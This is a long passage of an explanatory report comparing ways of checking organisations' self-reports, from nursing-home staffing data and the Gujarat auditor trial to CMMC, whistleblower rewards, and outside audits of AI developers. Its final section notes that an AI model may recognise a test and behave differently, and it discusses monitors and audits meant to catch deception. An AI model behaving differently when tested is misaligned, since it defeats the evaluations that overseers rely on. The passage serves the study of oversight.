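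CMS also looks for zero hours when it uses the data to alert state inspectors. HHS OIG's *CMS Use of Staffing Data To Inform State Oversight of Nursing Homes* found that the agency flags homes with no registered nurse hours but not those with some hours but fewer than eight. CMS rejected a recommendation to tell the states about every home that appears to break the eight-hour rule.

The payroll submissions themselves contain errors. HHS OIG's *CMS’s Processes Were Not Effective in Ensuring the Accuracy of Staffing Information* (2026) checked the hours that homes reported for registered nurses in March 2024 and found unsupported hours in 45 of 100 sampled items. From this sample, it estimated that homes reported about 938,000 unsupported hours that month, or 5% of the total. These hours were spread across about 53,000 nurses, roughly 18 hours each.

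Not all of these errors look like cheating. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, lists errors involving hours that nobody worked and hours worked by nurses without a proper licence, but also meal breaks, training, and hours that staff had worked but the home had left out. The audit doesn't establish how many errors were deliberate. Comparing the 5% with the earlier 12% also doesn't show how much exaggeration the switch removed, because the first figure covers only registered nurses and the second covers other care staff too.

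Some nursing homes have invented staffing figures. In December 2023 a jury convicted two companies that ran nursing homes near Pittsburgh of giving regulators false staffing information, although it acquitted the individual defendants, according to the Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Finds Pittsburgh-Area Nursing Homes Guilty of Healthcare Offenses* (2023). Employees had filled out staffing sheets with the names of people who weren't caring for residents and in some cases weren't in the building. A court ordered the companies to pay more than $15 million, according to the IRS's *Pittsburgh-area nursing home companies ordered to pay more than $15 million* (2025). Payroll records are harder to invent than staffing sheets, because wages are recorded in the accounts and employees notice mistakes in their pay. But homes still prepare the submissions, so CMS needs someone to check them against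 the original records. HHS OIG has recommended that CMS's payroll auditor also verify whether homes have corrected the errors found in earlier audits, and lists the recommendation as unimplemented.

### Sensors for hand hygiene

Electronic monitoring of hand hygiene uses sensors to detect when someone approaches a patient and whether they have used a dispenser. The system counts every occasion it can recognise in the rooms where the hospital has installed it, so the count doesn't depend on what staff remember or when an auditor visits.

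The devices agree fairly well with human observers when both are recording. In *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, the São Paulo study, the devices' figure was five points below the observers' in the first phase (51.0% against 56.3%) and six points above it in the second. With errors of that size, the devices can't distinguish a unit with 60% compliance from one with 65%, but they can detect a much larger change, such as the drop when no observer was present.

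Sensors also collect far more data than human observers. *Automated hand hygiene monitoring increases the understanding of poor compliance behaviour* (Hansen, Iversen and colleagues, 2019) describes a system of sensors on the beds, dispensers and staff name tags of two Danish hospital wards. The system recorded the equivalent of 127,601 observations of 79 staff in about eight months, while the infection-control teams in the German survey recorded 3,392 opportunities in almost two years. Average compliance on the Danish wards was 46%, close to the 40% that the São Paulo devices recorded when no observer was there.

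Recording alone doesn't seem to make staff clean their hands more often. In the São Paulo and German intensive care units, the devices kept recording after the human observers left, but staff cleaned their hands less. Staff reacted to people and largely ignored the sensors, so the sensors gave a more realistic figure. If a hospital began to discipline staff based on sensor data, staff might start performing for the sensors, for example by pressing a dispenser as they walked past.

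Feedback based on the data might improve hygiene, but researchers need to choose carefully how they measure improvement. *Hand hygiene monitoring technology*, the protocol for a systematic review of such trials, named directly observed compliance as its primary outcome. By that measure, a system could appear successful even if staff cleaned their hands more often only when an observer was present.

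A design from a Thai intensive care unit avoids this problem. In *A Comparison Study of Hand-Wash Rate of Medical Personnel*, Mahapasuthanon and Nilaratanakul (2023) first ran their sensor system without feedback or alarms to get a baseline, which they planned to compare with the period after staff began receiving feedback and alarms. The same sensors can measure both periods, so a switch from human observers to machines can't be mistaken for a change in behaviour. The evidence that sensors can measure hand hygiene is much stronger than the evidence that they improve it.

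### Surprise inspections of hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, inspects them without notice. In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied whether patients fared differently during these inspections. Using records from 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, they compared Medicare patients admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The two groups had similar characteristics, reasons for admission and procedures, so a difference in deaths would probably reflect something the hospitals did.

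| | Died within 30 days, ordinary weeks | Died within 30 days, inspection weeks | Adjusted difference (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 7.21% | 7.03% | −0.12 | −0.22 to −0.01 |
| Major teaching hospitals | 6.41% | 5.93% | −0.38 | −0.74 to −0.03 |

Both confidence intervals come close to zero. As a further check, the researchers shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the real reduction was larger than 99.5% of those from the shuffled dates.

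The reduction was reversible, which suggests that hospitals were capable of somewhat better care than they gave in ordinary weeks. About 1.46 million of the patients arrived in the weeks around an inspection. If their death rate had also been 0.12 points lower, the number of deaths avoided would have been

1,462,339 × 0.0012 ≈ 1,750.

The confidence interval runs from about 150 to 3,200. The calculation also assumes that hospitals could keep up the effort of an inspection week all year, which nobody has shown.

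It isn't clear what the hospitals did better. Rates of one common hospital infection, deaths after cardiac arrest and two standard measures of patient safety did not change significantly. Anupam Jena, one of the researchers, called an inspection "an enormous fire drill" in Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017), and had thought the distraction might harm patients. In Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, Jena suggested that greater focus might have influenced doctors' decisions.

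Unannounced inspections stop a hospital from preparing in advance, but the inspector still sees only how it behaves during an inspection, which may differ from how it behaves the rest of the year. A study summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (2018) found no difference in surgical deaths between hospitals with independent accreditation and those that only had state inspections. Both groups were inspected, so this doesn't show that inspection is useless.

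Unannounced inspections can also become predictable. In US nursing homes, inspectors arrive unannounced, interview residents and staff, review records and watch care being given (Skinner and Stevenson, 2025, *Nursing Home Surveyor and Survey Team Characteristics Across States*). But these inspections are supposed to happen every year, and the rise in staffing the week before suggests that many homes know roughly when to expect one. Grabowski told McKnight's that inspectors should know whether the staffing they see is typical, which they could check against the payroll records.

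An inspection regime also needs enough inspectors. *Virginia nursing homes are short-staffed* (Wang, 2026) reports that the agencies overseeing the state's nursing homes are short of staff too, and that the state won't clear its inspection backlog until the end of 2027 at the earliest. Nursing homes under such a backlog have little reason to expect a visit, announced or not.

### Random inspections in California

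Safety inspectors often go where there has been an accident or a complaint, which makes it hard to tell what their visits achieve. A workplace that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have fewer injuries the next year even if no inspector comes. California's workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspections at random, so researchers could separate the effect of a visit from the reasons for it.

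*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible for inspection but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries, and their costs for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injuries at work, were 26% lower, as Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the employers' survival, though with 818 workplaces they could have missed a small effect.

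The US Department of Labor notes in its review of the study that injuries fell after the inspection. In the hospitals that Barnett and colleagues studied, the improvement disappeared after the inspectors left. The difference may depend on the kind of change. A guard fitted to a dangerous machine makes it safer for years, whereas a doctor who pays closer attention during an inspection can stop the following week.

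Random selection can also be used to estimate how common a problem is. Suppose a regulator inspects 400 of 10,000 workplaces at random and finds violations at 120. It would estimate that 30% of all 10,000 have violations, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. The same inspections can test self-assessments. If all 400 employers had certified beforehand that they met the rules, the gap between certified and observed compliance would be 30 points.

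The drawback of purely random inspection is that inspectors spend much of their time at workplaces with few problems. In Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, Levine, Johnson and Toffel later studied a federal programme that concentrates on the most dangerous workplaces, which have injury rates two to four times the national average. Targeting sends inspectors where they can prevent more injuries. But if a regulator picks its targets from injury rates that employers report themselves, an employer can avoid inspection by not reporting some injuries.

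### Observers of normal work in aviation

Airlines use the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) to find out how crews work on ordinary flights. Trained observers sit in the cockpit and note the difficulties the crew meet, the mistakes they make and how they deal with them. The airline agrees not to punish anyone for what the observers record. It pools the observations without names, so the results describe how its flights generally run and can't be used against a particular pilot. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the method grew out of Delta Air Lines' attempt to find out how a three-day teamwork course had affected its pilots' work.

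The FAA and an airline industry task force later adapted the audit to maintenance and to ramp work, the servicing of parked aircraft. Colleagues observe the technicians under a strict rule against punishment, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. *Implementation Guideline for Maintenance Line Operations Safety Assessment (M-LOSA) and Ramp LOSA* (Ma and Rankin, 2012) divides the process into 11 steps, starting with senior management's approval. The airline then has to train its observers, collect and validate their observations, enter them in a database, analyse them and report the results to employees, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. Validation matters because observers may otherwise disagree about what counts as an error.

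This kind of observation can reveal much that signed records leave out. The observers at the British maintenance facility saw errors most of the time, even though technicians presumably took more care than usual while being watched. The promise not to punish technicians gives them one less reason to hide a shortcut, but it can't eliminate the observer effect.

The same promise limits what outsiders can do with the results. Without names, nobody can use the data to check whether a technician signed truthfully for a particular job. The observers are independent of the person they watch but work for the same airline, which decides where to send them and what to publish. A regulator that demanded the records to impose fines would probably get fewer candid ones. An airline can learn from the audit which procedures its staff don't follow, but the audit makes aircraft safer only if the airline then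 changes something.

### More accurate reports or better conduct

Only some of these methods have made the reported figures more accurate. Others improved conduct without anyone testing whether organisations described themselves more truthfully.

| Design | Effect on accuracy | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll data | Corrected inflated staffing figures at most nursing homes, with some errors remaining | Possibly fewer days without a nurse, after CMS attached a penalty |
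| Hand hygiene sensors | Gave a more realistic rate than visible observers | Little sign of improvement from recording alone |
| Surprise hospital inspections | Unknown | Fewer deaths, but only during the inspection week |
| Random workplace inspections | Unknown | Fewer injuries and lower costs |
| Line Operations Safety Audit | Reveals errors missing from the records, but not which records are false | Unknown |

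The gap between self-assessment and practice can shrink because practice improves or because the reported figure becomes more accurate. Suppose an employer claims 95% compliance and an inspection programme raises its actual compliance from 60% to 66%. The gap narrows from 35 points to 29, but the employer still claims 95%, so a customer who reads only that claim learns nothing new. If the regulator instead publishes a measured figure of 60%, the customer has the right number, but the workplace is no safer. Payroll data had the second effect on nursing homes. It showed families that a home had no registered nurse on some days, but it did not fill those shifts.

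## Designs that change what auditors and staff gain by telling the truth

An auditor who can measure a factory's pollution accurately may still report a lower figure if the factory is paying. Staff who know about a mistake may keep quiet if they would lose their jobs for reporting it. Better instruments don't help in either case, so some regulators and researchers have tried to change what people gain or lose by reporting what they know.

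### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator, which already required many industrial plants to have an outside firm audit their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor could lose the client by reporting a violation and risked little by falsely reporting compliance unless somebody measured the emissions again.

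Under this arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Poor equipment can't explain that pattern, because random errors would scatter readings on both sides of the true value rather than cluster them just under the limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. That difference of 52 percentage points is almost twice the gap between German physicians' estimates of their own hand hygiene and what observers recorded, even though the emissions reports came from outside auditors.

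The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the rest under the old one. Plants in the new system no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random, so an auditor couldn't win business by being lenient. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, whatever they found. Independent staff returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and measured the same emissions again. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks.

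Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary from plant to plant). The worst polluters made most of the cuts. Duflo and colleagues measured both the accuracy of audits and the plants' emissions in the same trial, which few studies of inspections or automatic records have done. The plants probably responded because an honest report could lead the regulator to order a serious violator to close. Where a regulator ignores the reports, the same reform might make audits accurate without reducing pollution.

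The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the same plants got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. Auditors may have become honest because they no longer depended on the plants for work, or because they feared back-checks would expose them. Pay for accuracy started later, but for all the auditors in the new system at once, and by then their work had been checked for a year. Testing every combination of the first three changes would take eight groups of plants (2 × 2 × 2). With 473 plants, each group would have about 59, which might be too few to detect anything but large effects.

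A regulator that wants the same result should therefore be wary of adopting only the cheapest part. Back-checks also need something a second team can measure again. Emissions can change between visits, so one discrepancy doesn't prove that an auditor lied, but an auditor whose readings are repeatedly lower than the back-checks should have to explain why.

### Outside certification of US defence contractors

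The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to address contractors' scoring of their own cybersecurity, and simplified it in 2024. CMMC checks whether contractors meet existing security requirements, and adds new ones only at its highest level. In 2022 the department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation of the security standard, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

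| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Assessment under the original plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | Self-assessment every year | Unchanged |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | Self-assessment or outside assessment every three years | Self-assessment, with some government checks |
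| 3 | The same, on high-priority programmes facing sophisticated attackers | 134 | Government assessment every three years | Suspended |

At level 2, an outside assessor examines the contractor's policies and technical records, interviews employees and tests selected security measures. The Defense Department learns much more from this than from a total score in a database. But a certificate generally lasts three years, and the contractor only has to affirm once a year that it still complies, so for most of that time the department is again relying on the contractor's word.

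The contractor also chooses and pays the assessor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits the assessors, presents this as an advantage. A contractor can find an assessor in an online marketplace and hire it by private agreement, without a government form. But an assessor with a reputation for strictness then has reason to worry about getting its next contract.

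CMMC's code of professional conduct bars assessors from certifying a company they have advised, as Smithers' *Why a CMMC Assessor Cannot Offer Consultation Services to the Same Company* explains. The federal rules in the eCFR require assessment firms to keep records of the organisations they have consulted for, send a team of at least two certified assessors, and check the accuracy of their data before submitting it. These rules stop assessors from grading their own advice, but assessors may still want to please their clients.

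The bodies that supervise the assessors have also had problems. Nextgov's *DOD’s Cybersecurity Accreditation Partner Working to Address Conflict of Interest Issues* (2021) reported that, early in the programme, the accreditation body depended on fees from the auditors it had to approve and from consultants who paid to use its logo, and that some of its board members owned consulting firms. The DoD Inspector General (2025) later examined how 11 assessment firms had obtained their authorisation and found that officials had ensured they met ten of the 12 requirements. The Cyber AB had authorised two firms without keeping a signed agreement and code of conduct on file, and four without verifying that the person in charge of quality control was certified. For all 11, it had failed to verify adequately that the firm had both a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead. These paperwork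 and staffing failures don't show that any firm passed a contractor it should have failed.

CMMC's closest equivalent to a back-check is the government's right to reassess a contractor itself. Under the eCFR rules, officials may do this when a certificate is in doubt, such as after a report from the accreditation body or from someone who knows the company's security. The Gujarat back-checks were random, so an auditor could never be sure of avoiding one, whereas a CMMC assessor who passes a weak contractor may face no consequences if nobody complains.

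Adding random checks needn't mean reassessing everyone. About 2,000 contractors have obtained level 2 certificates since early 2025, according to The Cyber AB, from more than 110 assessment firms, or roughly 18 each. Suppose the government reassessed a random 5% of them, which is 100 contractors. A firm that had wrongly passed ten contractors would then have about a 40% chance that the government would re-examine at least one:

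1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Whether that is enough to deter a firm depends on what it would lose, such as its authorisation to assess anybody.

Without such checks, the 2,000 certificates show that many contractors can pass an assessment, but not how accurate the assessments are. A contractor could learn to produce the right documents faster than it learns to protect its network, although assessors also test some of the protections directly. The Cyber AB, which has to meet the same security standard, says it paid for a mock assessment first and adopted wording that others had strongly recommended as a way to pass. It considers much of this documentation excessive for the security it provides.

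The Cyber AB is more persuasive on the weakness of self-assessment because it admits to having had the problem itself. It says its self-assessments were less rigorous than the mock assessment and the government assessment that followed. It says this is because the IT and security staff who carry out a self-assessment must report faults to company leaders, who may see those faults as signs of poor work. As an accreditation body that helps run the outside assessment programme, the Cyber AB has an obvious interest in arguing for it, but it could have done so without criticising its own staff's work.

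### Where CMMC stands in late 2026

The Defense Department planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. The first began on 10 November 2025 and allowed contractors to assess themselves. From 10 November 2026, many contractors handling controlled unclassified information would have needed an outside assessment to compete for contracts. Government assessments at level 3 were to follow in November 2027, and CMMC was to apply in full a year later.

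On 13 July 2026, four months before outside assessments were due to become widespread, the Department of War suspended the second phase. It told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside and government assessments from current solicitations and existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Contractors must still meet the security standard and assess themselves, and the government still carries out selected assessments.

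In October the department's reform task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The steps include clearer guidance for assessors and possibly a narrower restart of the second phase, according to *CMMC Pause*, a summary of that reporting by the security company Hive Systems. The department had approved none of the steps by 30 October.

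The department's main reason for the pause was the cost to small businesses. It had estimated that a first outside assessment at level 2 would cost a small company about $102,000, with about $31,000 going to the assessor and the rest covering the company's own preparation and time. The Small Business Administration, a separate federal agency, puts the total cost of compliance at up to $594,000. If both estimates are right, the assessment and the preparation for it make up about 17% of that $594,000. Much of the remainder would pay for security that contractors handling this information have been required to have since 2017.

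CSIS points out that some critics confuse these costs. A company that has told the government it meets all 110 requirements should not need to buy missing protections when an assessor arrives. If it does, the expense partly reflects how wrong its self-assessment was. Hive Systems reports that many of the 997 responses to the department's request for comments complained about software licences, specialised systems and documentation, although some also objected to assessors' fees.

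The case for the pause is stronger for companies that shouldn't have needed level 2. Large contractors have required it of small suppliers whose work doesn't currently involve controlled information, in case it does later. There may also have been too few assessors. The programme had 633 certified assessors in late 2025, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that the department had not shown this was enough. The Cyber AB counted more than 1,100 by August 2026 but did not expect full capacity until the end of 2028. A department in a hurry to buy weapons might have had to waive the requirement for many contracts, and the office warned that relying on waivers would undermine the programme's purpose.

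CMMC's difficulties also show that an outside assessment needs enough political support to stay in force before it can narrow the gap between what companies report and what they do. The contractors who must pay for it see the cost immediately, but nobody can count the thefts it prevents.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

With outside assessments suspended, contractors' statements about their own security matter more, and so does the law on false statements. In *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, the lawyers Ramish and Prince (2026) argue that the pause may increase contractors' exposure to the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a company can't protect itself by refusing to check whether its statements are true.

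A private person who knows about a false claim, often a current or former employee, can sue on the government's behalf. The lawsuit stays secret at first while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. If it does, the whistleblower normally receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered. If it declines and the whistleblower wins alone, the share is 25% to 30%. A court can reduce the share of someone who planned the fraud, and a person convicted of a crime for taking part gets nothing. Employees dismissed for reporting are entitled to reinstatement and double back pay.

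A company that loses must pay three times what the government lost, plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each false claim. A court may reduce the multiple to two if the company reports the violation promptly and cooperates. MORSECORP, the contractor whose head of security sued after it overstated its cybersecurity score, settled for $4.6 million before interest. A 15% to 25% share of that is $690,000 to $1.15 million, which for many people would make up for a damaged career.

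These rules affect both the chance that a dishonest company is caught and how much it loses if it is. Suppose a contractor overstates its work to obtain $1 million that the government would not otherwise have paid, and must pay back three times that if caught. Leaving aside the penalty for each claim, overstating is profitable on average only if the chance of detection is below a third. If the contractor expects to settle for double, that threshold rises to a half. The rewards raise the chance of detection because every employee who knows the truth becomes a possible plaintiff.

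There is some evidence that financial rewards lead employees to report fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in industries where whistleblowers had little prospect of a reward under the False Claims Act. The law applies more often in health care because the government pays for much of it. But health care differs from other industries in many ways, and nobody randomly assigned the rewards, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial.

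The record of defence contractors is less encouraging. The False Claims Act applied throughout the years in which they scored their own compliance with security requirements, and The Cyber AB cites their poor compliance as proof that the Act didn't deter them. That slightly overstates the case, since nobody knows how they would have behaved without the Act. Still, a whistleblower has to know that a statement is false, find a lawyer and risk years of litigation. In many small companies, the only person who understands the requirements may be the one who filled in the score.

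Critics of rewards worry that employees will let a fraud grow because their share grows with it, or will go to court before telling anyone who could fix the problem. The law discourages waiting because generally only the first person to file can collect, so an employee who delays may lose the reward to a colleague. It does less to get employees to raise the problem before suing. The rewards also depend on a false claim for government money, so an employee who knows that a company has misled the public about a product the government doesn't buy has no case under this law, however dangerous the product is.

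### Protected reporting in aviation

Paying informants doesn't help much when the only person who knows about an error is the person who made it. Aviation regulators have tried to get people to report their own errors by limiting the punishment. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have been able to report errors and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it, because aviation staff were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes the names before it adds reports to a database that researchers and airlines can search.

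This immunity is limited. The FAA may still record a violation it learns of from another source, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they sent NASA a report within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the person must not have committed another in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents, crimes, or a lack of qualification or competence. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

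Many US airlines also run their own programmes under agreements with the FAA. A committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union reviews each report and agrees how to respond. These programmes exclude crimes, drug and alcohol use, deliberate falsification and intentional disregard for safety.

The exclusions are hard to apply to some signed maintenance records. A mechanic who realises at home that he forgot a step has good reason to report it, while one who knowingly signs for work that nobody did has no protection. It is less clear whether the exclusions apply to an engineer who signs for a colleague's job without checking it, as most of those in the Australian survey admitted doing. A committee might accept the report if the engineer honestly assumed the work was fine, but an engineer who isn't sure the committee will accept it may prefer to say nothing.

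The most striking evidence that protection leads staff to report more errors comes from Denmark, which passed a law in 2001 giving aviation staff confidentiality and freedom from punishment for most errors they reported. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Actual errors and hazards can't have increased sixtyfold in a year, so most of the increase must have come from ones that controllers would previously have kept to themselves. However, the same law made reporting compulsory and allowed fines for failing to report. As in Gujarat, the changes came together, so we can't tell from the total whether controllers were responding to the protection or to the threat of fines.

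Staff reports are most useful for discovering faults that managers didn't know to look for. They don't provide an error rate, because staff choose what to send in. More reports also don't necessarily mean that safety has improved.

The main objection is that protection can shield wrongdoers from punishment. Southwest Airlines used a disclosure programme to avoid a penalty for missed crack inspections while it was still flying some of the aircraft. An employee could similarly file a report after every risky shortcut to avoid being punished for it. If the regulator would have discovered the violation anyway, it gives up a penalty and gains nothing by offering protection.

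Supporters reply that a regulator can't punish errors it never hears about. The exclusions for deliberate acts and the five-year limit also make the protection less useful to habitual offenders. The Southwest case is a reason to verify a company's correction before granting the protection. Perhaps companies should also be treated more strictly than individuals, because an airline saves money each day it keeps an uninspected aircraft in service, while a mechanic seldom gains from an honest mistake.

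Protected reporting and rewards can also conflict. A mechanic may be less willing to describe a mistake to colleagues if one of them could use it in a lawsuit against the employer for a reward. Protection is meant for honest errors and rewards for exposing deliberate deception, but staff don't always know in advance whether a lawyer will see a mistake as error or deception.

| Design | Fault it addresses | Strength of evidence | Cost |
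|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central payment and back-checks (Gujarat) | Auditors who please the firms that hire them | Strong for the whole package, from a randomised trial; unknown for each part | Proper audit fees and repeat measurements of a sample |
| Outside certification chosen and paid for by the contractor (CMMC) | Untested or careless self-scores | Weak; no random re-measurement of certified contractors | About $102,000 for a small company's first level 2 assessment |
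| Whistleblower rewards (False Claims Act) | Deliberate false statements that insiders know about | Moderate, from comparisons between industries | 15% to 30% of the money recovered, plus long lawsuits |
| Protected reporting (aviation) | Honest errors that staff would otherwise hide | Moderate for more reports; weak for greater safety | Staff to study the reports, and some penalties given up |

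## Outside verification now being tried at AI developers

The Gujarat reform stopped plants from choosing and paying their own auditors and added random re-measurement, whereas CMMC let contractors choose and pay their own assessors. AI developers and legislators face the same choices. Because so much of the evidence is secret, they also have to decide what an assessor may see, who may redact the report and who must act on a bad finding. By December 2026 the law had settled few of these questions, so the most ambitious arrangements were voluntary agreements between developers and assessors.

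### What the law requires someone to verify

California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its safeguards against them. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report disclosing the extent to which it involved outside evaluators. A developer that involved none could comply by saying so. Developers that hire evaluators decide whom to hire, what to pay them and what to show them.

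The law gives public bodies the power to check companies' claims, but the checking itself is less developed so far. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, whose lead writer is Scott Singer, concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state also has to decide how detailed a company's framework must be, which affects verification because officials can only hold a company to commitments it has written down.

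New York's RAISE Act follows California's model. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, and it creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Neither state requires developers to hire an independent auditor.

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that the code's second draft already included external evaluation. Under the final code, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to testing the models themselves. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been assessed, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't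 find one. The second exception could matter a great deal while evaluators are scarce.

Signatories still choose their evaluators, but if a company's information is insufficient, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This is the clearest power any of these laws gives a regulator to replace a developer's self-assessment with its own measurement.

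California and Europe otherwise start from what the company writes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes the company's own processes for managing risk and serves as its compliance document in both jurisdictions.

Three major AI proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act provides for independent verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards, so the verifiers might have to judge companies by the companies' own frameworks. This would expose false claims but would not address frameworks that promise too little.

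Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so developers would no longer choose who assesses them. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

### A proposal for auditing whole companies

Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed design for such checks in January 2026. Under their design, auditors would use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims, and would also judge its practices against outside standards. They would examine the whole company, because testing only one part may lead to the wrong conclusion about the rest.

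Audits differ in how much they can establish, so the proposal defines four levels of assurance. The costs in the table are loose estimates.

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they could find | What they could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, some internal documents, written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything hidden | $300,000–$600,000 |
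| 2: moderate | Months | Samples of logs, records of incidents and decisions, staff from several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas they did not sample; sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Years | Every model, and any system, process or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
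| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware, facilities at short notice | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January they considered level 1 achievable immediately and level 2 by the middle of the year. They thought the technology for levels 3 and 4 might be ready during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

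A level 2 audit might not have caught the lapse in Anthropic's biological weapons filter. Auditors at that level compare policy with practice in the areas they sample. Anthropic had not listed its feedback platforms as a source of risk, so an auditor who sampled from the company's list would have missed them. Level 3 auditors would have had a better chance of catching the lapse, because all of the company's activities are in scope at that level unless there is a reason to exclude them.

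The levels also differ in who pays the auditor. The developer can pay at levels 1 and 2, though level 2 adds safeguards such as published terms, limits on staff moving between developers and auditors, and a requirement that auditors have a range of income sources. Only level 3 requires the money to come from someone other than the audited company. That was one of the main features of the Gujarat reform, and no developer has reached the level that requires it.

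Brundage and colleagues also want to prevent lenient auditing. They propose standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and an official "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of US public companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Level 4 adds unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and several independently selected audit teams, whose results people could compare.

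For the largest companies, the demands on staff time and the exposure of secrets are probably bigger obstacles than price. A small developer might not be able to afford $1 million, which is one argument for reserving level 2 for the leading companies.

Someone also has to act on an audit's findings. Under the proposal, boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and government purchasers will give companies further reasons to seek audits. Some of the proposal's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be natural candidates to carry out the audits. These contributors therefore have an interest in the proposal's adoption, although they signed as individuals.

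### Why assessors want to work inside the company

Developers have usually treated outside assessment as an optional supplement. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' industry body, describes a process in which internal teams assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards. Third parties can support both stages "where appropriate", for example by confirming a result or adding expertise the company lacks.

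Until recently, outside verification often meant testing a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the most severe risks come from models that a company uses internally before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, which an assessor can't learn by questioning a model. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

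An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access to internal systems and staff. Anthropic compares this to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners at the largest banks. The comparison is limited because an AI developer that invites evaluators can choose them and end the arrangement, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger third-party assessment of its models and safety practices. It also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like" access. It named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators and said it was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

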